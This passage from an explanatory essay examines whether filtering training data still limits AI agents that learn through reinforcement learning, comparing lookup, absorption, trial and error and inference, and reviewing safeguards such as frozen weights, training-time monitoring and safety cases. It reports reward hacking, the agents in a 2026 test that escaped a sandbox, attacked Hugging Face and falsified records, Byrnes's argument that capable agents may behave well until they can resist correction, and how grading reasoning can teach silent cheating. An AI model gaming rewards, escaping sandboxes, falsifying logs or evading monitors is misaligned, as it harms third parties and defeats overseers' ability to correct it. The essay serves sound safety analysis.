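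The improvement came from experience. In a simpler set-up, the model Kimi K3 gained 16.9 points when it could read the full record of its earlier attempts, but only 0.3 when it kept nothing between attempts. It also improved more with the full record than with several methods that summarised the experience into lessons, because a summary can keep a wrong conclusion and leave out the evidence against it.

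However, agents often settled for a strategy that partly worked instead of looking for a better one. In a game about a haunted inn, one agent learned which rooms were safe for which guests, but didn't plan ahead and left a later guest with nowhere to stay.

No corpus contained the rules of these games, so in that respect the agents were like a model trained on a filtered corpus. The games show that such an agent can learn simple unfamiliar rules in a handful of attempts, without RL. But the games list the valid actions at every step and respond consistently. An agent learning a scientific subject that had been filtered from its corpus would have to think of the options itself, perhaps without knowing the vocabulary, and interpret noisy results.

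After one agent discovers something, other models may be able to learn it with little compute. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers saved the rollouts from an RL run and trained a fresh copy of the base model to predict them, in their original order. The copy matched the performance of the RL-trained model, even though the researchers didn't separate correct attempts from incorrect ones. They take this to suggest that much of the compute in RL goes into discovering better behaviour, and less into learning it.

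Kourabi and Patel report that developers already reuse old RL attempts as data for earlier stages of training. If one of those attempts contained a rediscovered ability, later models could learn it even if their developers had filtered out every human document on the subject. But the experiment started from the same base model each time, so it doesn't show how well one model's attempts teach a different model.

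### Working it out from what remains

A model might also reconstruct a filtered subject from the subjects that stayed in the corpus. If a developer removed medicine, for example, a model that reasons well enough could work out some of it from chemistry and physiology, which developers keep because they are useful. The developer couldn't prevent this by removing the ability to reason, because the model needs it for everything else. The model could do this without any change to its weights, but RL on unrelated tasks could make it better at it by improving its reasoning.

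Many facts don't follow from general principles, though. A model can't deduce which of several plausible drugs worked best in a trial. Errors also accumulate. If a procedure depends on ten details and the model infers each one correctly 80% of the time, the chance that all ten are right is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

Inference is most useful when combined with trial and error, because a model can correct guesses that it can test. Without a test, it may be unable to identify which details are wrong.

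Marosi and Antal provide some of the best evidence on how much removed knowledge general training can supply. They trained chess models only on games in which no check occurs. At the first check in a new game, these models ranked the player's actual move highest among the legal replies in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for normally trained models. The models had learned nearly everything about which legal reply was good by training on games without checks.

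It had taught them much less about which replies were legal. The researchers compared pairs of positions in which the same two moves swapped legality. A model that ignored the position would score zero. A model with 9.7 million weights preferred the legal move in both positions in 65% of pairs, and one with 163 million weights did so in 78%, compared with 93% to 97% for normally trained models. Larger models had evidently learned more of the rule, but not all of it.

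The study also gives a formula for the separate contributions of a skill's own training examples and of the other material in the corpus. For models with the same general ability,

odds(f) = f × odds(1) + (1 − f) × odds(0)

Here f is the share of the skill's training examples that the developer keeps, and odds(f) is the model's odds of choosing a legal reply over one that leaves the king in danger. A normally trained model has odds(1), and a model that never trained on the skill has odds(0). The formula predicted the results well for chess and country capitals, but not for several other skills.

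In chess, the ratio of odds(0), for a model trained without the relevant examples, to odds(1), for a normal model, fell from about 13% to about 1.4% as the models improved. The model trained without the examples fell further behind a normal model of the same general ability, even though it became quicker to learn the skill once given examples. If large language models behave similarly, then as they improve, a filter will become better at preventing them from inferring the removed subject, but worse at preventing them from learning it through later exposure.

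These chess models predicted each move without writing out any reasoning, so the experiments tested what a model learns from related material more than what it can deduce. The filtered biology models had no training in extended reasoning either. The main argument that models could infer removed material concerns very capable reasoners, and nobody has published a test of one whose developers removed a subject from its training data and documented what they removed.

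### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have run large-scale RL on a filtered model and then measured how much it knew about the removed subject. AlphaProof may come closest, because Hubert and colleagues removed Lean code from its pretraining corpus and later used RL to make it very good at proving theorems in Lean. But they taught it Lean from human proofs before RL began, so its success doesn't show what RL could have done without those proofs.

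Suitable starting models already exist. The documentation for EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, one of the models from O'Brien and colleagues' study, describes a set of 18 models that differ only in their filtering or other safeguards, and mentions post-training as possible future work. On the two stricter tests of weapons-related knowledge, the unfiltered model scores 43.0% and 36.3%, while the most strongly filtered model scores 35.4% and 24.4%.

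These models don't follow instructions and often repeat themselves, so they would probably need some fine-tuning on harmless examples before RL could work. The experiment would then give a filtered model and its unfiltered twin identical training, in several versions:

1. RL on mathematics and programming, without tools. If the filtered model caught up, inference would be the likely explanation.
2. RL with a search tool, with retrieved text masked. Any further recovery would suggest that the agent absorbs some of what it reads in spite of the mask.
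3. The same training, but with the agent also learning to predict the retrieved text. This would measure absorption at full strength.
4. RL on the filtered subject itself, with an automatic check and no documents. This would test trial and error.

A programming language would be a better subject than biology for the whole experiment, because a compiler and unit tests could supply the rewards and success wouldn't create a dangerous model. Marosi and Antal have already shown that filtering the corpus can keep a model from learning a programming language. They removed most of the text about Rust from the corpus of a model with 7 billion weights, and later restored the ability by training on the missing text. Nobody has reported trying to restore it with only a compiler.

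RL might make both models better at taking tests, so the useful measure is how much of the gap between them closes:

share recovered = 1 − (U₁ − F₁) / (U₀ − F₀)

U and F are the closed-book scores of the unfiltered and filtered models, with 0 for before RL and 1 for after. On the second of EleutherAI's tests, the gap between the models before RL is 11.9 points. If they scored 40% and 34% after RL, the gap would be 6 points, and the filtered model would have recovered about half of the original gap. The test has 1,076 questions, so each score has a margin of error of nearly 3 points, and the test could miss a small recovery. A stronger pair of models would have a larger gap and make the result clearer.

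The researchers would also need to give the models many attempts at each question, to distinguish knowledge a model lacks from knowledge it rarely uses. They would need to record every page the agents opened. If training on unrelated mathematics closed most of the gap, filtering would offer little protection in any model that reasons well. If only the version that learns to predict retrieved text closed it, the protection would depend on what agents read during training.

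### The four routes compared

| Route | What carries the information | Do the weights change? | Evidence | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | A document or search result | No | Strong. Filtered models nearly matched unfiltered ones when they had the right abstract, and unlearned models regained much of their score through tools. | The information must be available, and the agent must find it and recognise it. |
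| Absorption | Text that the agent reads during training | Yes | Indirect. Models relearn withheld skills quickly from text, but these tests used supervised training. | Many RL methods mask retrieved text. |
| Trial and error | The environment's responses and the reward | Yes with RL, but an agent can also keep what it learns in its context | Good for simple games with hidden rules, untested for a filtered subject. | The agent needs a first success or partial rewards, and physical experiments are slow. |
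| Inference | Related subjects that stayed in the corpus | Not necessarily, though RL may improve the reasoning | Weak. Chess models worked out part of a rule they had never seen applied. | Many facts don't follow from general principles, and errors accumulate without a check. |

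## Which safeguards work when agents learn mostly from experience?

Filtering the corpus still helps if an agent starts from human text. But developers also have to control what the agent practises, what earns it a reward and which tools it can use, and they have to keep testing what it has learned. This is easiest when the model's weights stop changing before release, because the developer can test that version thoroughly, and harder when the model keeps learning while people use it. An agent that learned without any human text would be the hardest case, since it might not share human concepts or language.

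### Text first, then frozen weights

Most current models are closest to this case. Their developers pretrain them on text, then train them with a lot of RL, and stop changing the weights before release.

Filtering the pretraining text still limits what a model that learns mostly from experience can recall. It also makes a first success less likely if the model later practises on the missing subject. But filtering can't stop the model from looking things up or control what it learns from RL tasks, so the developer also has to screen those tasks and whatever the model can read while working on them.

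OpenAI has made a change that could help with this, although for another reason. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company says the responsible approach for now is to train frontier models without live internet access. An agent trained this way can read only what the developer has copied for it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* gives an internet cache as an example of a service that a model could access during training. Because a cache is stored text, a developer could filter it by the same rules as the corpus. Without that filtering, the agent could still learn from the cache about subjects left out of the corpus.

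The agent may get live search after release. A company that runs the model itself can restrict searches, withhold tools from some users and watch for misuse. Test results also stay valid longer than in the other two cases because the weights don't change, though new tools may still give the model new abilities.

Filtering matters more for open-weight models, because their users can remove those controls. O'Brien and colleagues found that adding circuit breaking to filtering gives some protection against hazardous information in the prompt, but every defence they tested failed when an attacker both trained the model further and put relevant documents in the prompt.

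Tests before release can also miss problems that only appear over long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running work that, during limited internal use, failed in new ways that the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before it restored limited access.

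### Weights that keep changing

If a model keeps learning from use, filtering the training corpus determines only its starting point. The developer can also screen new text, but a filter for documents on a subject may miss what an agent rediscovers about that subject by trial and error. The developer would have to check what the agent achieved as well as what it read.

Testing repeatedly and quickly becomes more important. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers typically plan evaluations before deployment, during training and after deployment. With continual learning, the evaluations during training and after deployment happen at the same time. Cursor's five-hour cycle could produce about 34 checkpoints a week, so if a full evaluation took a week, its results would be about 34 versions out of date.

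A developer could run short tests on every checkpoint, run the full evaluation less often, and keep old versions to return to. It could also penalise drift from the last fully tested version, though this would also slow useful learning.

A model might also have more than one current version. Javed wants users to be able to teach their own copies, and no developer could run a full evaluation on each of a million copies. Most would probably differ in harmless ways, but some users might deliberately teach their copy a hazardous subject.

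During training, when OpenAI is less certain of a model's alignment (whether the model reliably acts as its developers intend), it relies more heavily on sandboxing and monitoring. As the model gets wider access, alignment and system-level controls become more important. A model that kept learning after release would have wide access while its alignment was still as uncertain as during training. If it was meant to learn from the real world, its developer also couldn't keep it off the live internet.

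### No human text at all

When there is no corpus to filter, the closest equivalent is choosing the environment the agent learns in. If developers leave out any realistic model of viruses, for instance, the agent will have little chance to learn virology there. This is a strong control, but it lasts only while the agent stays in that environment. Developers who want the agent to make scientific discoveries will also want to include a lot of science.

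Many other safeguards depend on text too. The WMDP-Bio questions are in English, so an agent without language would do no better than chance, however much biology it had learned. Testers would have to set practical tasks instead. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests only works if it understands requests, and monitoring a model's reasoning only works if the reasoning is in a language the monitor can interpret.

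Anyone can see AlphaZero's moves, but its output doesn't include reasons for them, only probabilities for possible moves and an estimate of the game's result. In chess this hardly matters, because the worst outcome is a lost game. If a similar agent had access to a laboratory or a company's computers, limits on its tools and access would have to provide most of the protection.

Such an agent might later learn a human language so it could work with people. The developer could filter the text it learns from, but by then the agent might already have the abilities that filtering was meant to prevent.

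### Silver and Sutton's safety argument

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that learning from experience will increase some risks. An agent that pursues long-term goals on its own gives people fewer opportunities to intervene, and moving away from human data and human ways of thinking may make the agent harder to interpret. But they also see some safety benefits.

They expect an agent that keeps learning to cope better with change. It could work around broken hardware, or recognise that its behaviour is upsetting people and adjust. This is plausible, but an agent that can tell when people are upset could also learn to hide the behaviour that upsets them, if hiding it earns more reward.

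Physical experiments also take time, which may slow AI self-improvement. A drug designed with AI's help still has to go through trials, and similar delays should apply in medicine generally and in much of biology. Testing time limits software much less, because an agent can often test a change in seconds, and a lot of AI research consists of writing and testing software.

The most important benefit for choosing safeguards is that people can correct a bad reward. Silver and Sutton use the well-known thought experiment of an AI that maximises paperclip production until it has consumed all of the Earth's resources. They suggest that signs of human concern could change the reward long before then, much as people revise the goals they set for each other when they see someone gaming the system. They say this will often work but does not guarantee perfect alignment.

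### Correcting a fitness reward

Suppose a user asks an agent to help them get fitter, and the agent's reward is the number of steps, in thousands, that a wristband counts each day. The agent can choose from three plans. The numbers are invented:

| Plan | Steps (thousands) | User's satisfaction (0–10) | First reward: steps | Corrected reward: steps + 3 × satisfaction | Change in fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
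| Balanced exercise | 10 | 7 | 10 | 31 | +5% |
| Too much walking | 16 | 4 | 16 | 28 | −3% |
| Too much walking, with assurances that pain means progress | 16 | 8 | 16 | 40 | −3% |

The first reward favours too much walking, even though overwalking makes the user less fit. After the user complains, the developer adds satisfaction to the reward. Balanced exercise now scores 31 and plain overwalking scores 28, so the correction has worked as Silver and Sutton hope.

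But the third plan scores 40. Giving satisfaction more weight doesn't help, because with a weight of w, balanced exercise scores 10 + 7w and the third plan scores 16 + 8w, which is higher for every positive w. The user's satisfaction has become another proxy that the agent can raise without helping the user.

A new signal could fix this. Suppose the user's resting heart rate falls by 4 beats a minute with balanced exercise and rises by 2 with too much walking. If the score gains 3 points for each beat the rate falls and loses 3 for each beat it rises, balanced exercise scores 43 and too much walking scores 34. But someone has to realise that the signal is needed, and a user on the third plan is happy, so may not report a problem. Corrections work best when the harm is visible and reversible and the agent can't easily influence the person reporting it.

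### Byrnes's objection

In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Steven Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will come from reinforcement learning agents, but thinks their safety plan would fail. He works full-time on how to give such agents good motives, and says that no one, including him, has a good plan yet.

His first argument is that a capable enough agent will find a harmful way to score well on any reward of the kind they suggest. In one of his examples, an agent attaches the user's step counter to a paint shaker. If the counter then recorded 60,000 steps a day, the agent would outscore every plan in the table, even if the user's satisfaction fell to zero.

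Silver and Sutton's method uses user feedback to decide how to combine many signals. Byrnes replies that if every possible combination leads to dangerous behaviour, choosing cleverly among them doesn't help. The fitness example shows this on a small scale, since no weight on satisfaction made balanced exercise the best plan.

When developers notice a problem now, they can turn the agent off, change the reward and train it again. Byrnes expects this to keep working for a while, then to fail once agents plan well enough to treat correction as an obstacle. Such an agent might avoid correction by behaving well until nobody could stop it.

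A good reward might not be enough either. The agent plans using its own learned estimates of value, which can differ from the reward. Byrnes compares this to people who avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though their brain's reward system would favour taking it. An agent could similarly come to reject what its designers rewarded.

Byrnes's last argument, which bears directly on the independence claim, is that pretraining turns observations of people into behaviour, because a model that has learned to predict what a person would write will then write it. A pure RL agent can learn how people behave without becoming inclined to behave that way. He therefore takes the apparent niceness of current language models as some evidence that they are safe, but not as evidence that an agent trained without text would be.

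In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver answers some of these worries by saying that a system whose overall goal was human well-being would change its behavior as soon as its paperclips began to cause distress. He adds that this needs an enormous amount of research. Byrnes responds that an agent could also score well by forcing people to give happier signals. In a talk, Sutton questioned why people feel threatened by AIs that don't exist yet. Byrnes replies that Sutton already reasons about the abilities of future agents, so he can reason about their motives too.

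One commenter on Byrnes's post is more hopeful, arguing that developers may have to solve reward hacking before they can build extremely capable agents, so they would have a solution in time. Byrnes expected ordinary fixes to deal with the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 model in the near future, but he thinks such fixes will stop working for much more capable agents.

Byrnes's case is strongest for agents that can foresee and resist correction. He claims that every available reward is dangerous, but he supports this with examples instead of a proof, and he thinks a solution probably exists. For weaker agents, Silver and Sutton's modest claim that people can often correct a reward is probably right.

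### Agents that pursued a score

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the attack grew out of the agents' efforts to get a passing score and seemed mainly aimed at learning how the automatic scorer worked. Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they looked for ways to cheat.

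Removing hazardous text from the corpus would not have removed this motive. If the agents had known less about computer security, the attack might have been harder, but they would probably have been worse at legitimate programming too. The agents had started from human text and still behaved this way, so the human tendencies Byrnes describes don't reliably prevent this kind of behaviour.

The Hugging Face incident happened during testing, so it doesn't by itself show that RL caused the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to check whether such misbehaviour can be traced to particular RL runs.

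### Monitoring during training

OpenAI now monitors all its frontier RL runs. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. If the model has likely violated a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the system uses additional compute equal to 20% of the inference compute it monitors.

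The automated investigators are needed because training produces so many rollouts. A monitor that wrongly flagged one in a thousand of R1-Zero's rollouts would have raised about 27 false alarms an hour.

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes two tests of the system. When OpenAI replayed the July incident, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but an incident is easier to catch when the designers already know about it. In September, the system caught a new incident when a model reached the live internet during training. It flagged the model within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

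Monitoring also depends on whether a model's reasoning and actions reveal what it is doing, which OpenAI calls monitorability. The Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (InfoCom, 2026) says OpenAI found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

Training can make this worse if a grader reads the model's reasoning and lowers the reward whenever the model writes that it plans to cheat. Cheating without writing about it then gets a higher reward than cheating openly, so RL makes silent cheating more likely. OpenAI's guidelines therefore recommend hiding the reasoning from automated graders. They also recommend storing records in a form that nobody can alter. In the July incident, METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the records it evaluated.

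These methods would all be weaker for an agent that had never learned human language. Monitors could still watch its actions, but its reasoning might be unreadable. Classifiers could inspect its internal activity, but people would first have to learn which patterns corresponded to dangerous plans.

### Safety cases for training

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development as well, including training. Covering training matters for agents that act while they learn, because they can cause harm before anyone decides to release them.

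In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. By November, the company said it had introduced safety cases into its own process. Its *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development for models that reach the Critical threshold, regardless of release plans.

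A developer can argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability, or that other safeguards will contain the ability if the model has it. Filtering the training data supports the first argument, but the developer has to keep checking that the ability is absent as RL continues, since the model may relearn what was filtered out. The second argument depends on sandboxes, access limits and monitoring. The September guidelines cover only RL training, not deployment, so they don't settle what to do about a model that keeps learning after release.

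Measuring ability is also difficult. InfoCom reports that OpenAI wants to base shared capability limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(L / T)

Here L is the total pretraining penalty and T is the number of tokens. Lower perplexity means better predictions, and a model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. OpenAI would combine perplexity with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity doesn't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

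This is a serious limitation if the source claim is true. RL could make an agent much better at carrying out tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so perplexity would not reflect the improvement. For an agent that had never learned language, text perplexity would be almost useless as a measure of ability. Evaluators would have to rely mostly on tests of practical tasks.

### What filtering adds to the other safeguards

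Filtering arguably becomes more valuable as agents learn more from experience, provided they still start with text. It slows relearning of the removed material, which gives the other safeguards more time to work.

Suppose a developer tests a model every 1,000 steps during RL, and each test has a 70% chance of detecting a dangerous ability that has begun to appear. Without filtering, the ability takes 300 steps to go from the first detectable signs to a dangerous level. The chance that a test falls in that period and catches it is

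0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21

If filtering stretches the period to 3,000 steps, three tests fall within it, and the chance that at least one catches the ability is

1 − 0.3³ ≈ 0.97

These numbers are invented, and the second calculation assumes that the tests fail independently. If all three tests use the wrong questions, or the model hides the ability each time, repeated testing helps much less. But the example shows why filtering can be useful even when an agent will eventually get around it.

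Filtering also takes little compute, with O'Brien and colleagues' classifier using under 1% of training compute. OpenAI's 20% figure for monitoring is a share of inference compute, so the two aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a developer could do both. Because filtering happens before the model exists, the model can't interfere with it, whereas an agent in training may learn to evade a monitor.

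The extra time may shrink as models improve, since Marosi and Antal's more capable models learned a missing skill from fewer examples. If this also holds for RL, developers will have to test each generation of models more often than the last to get the same benefit from a filter.
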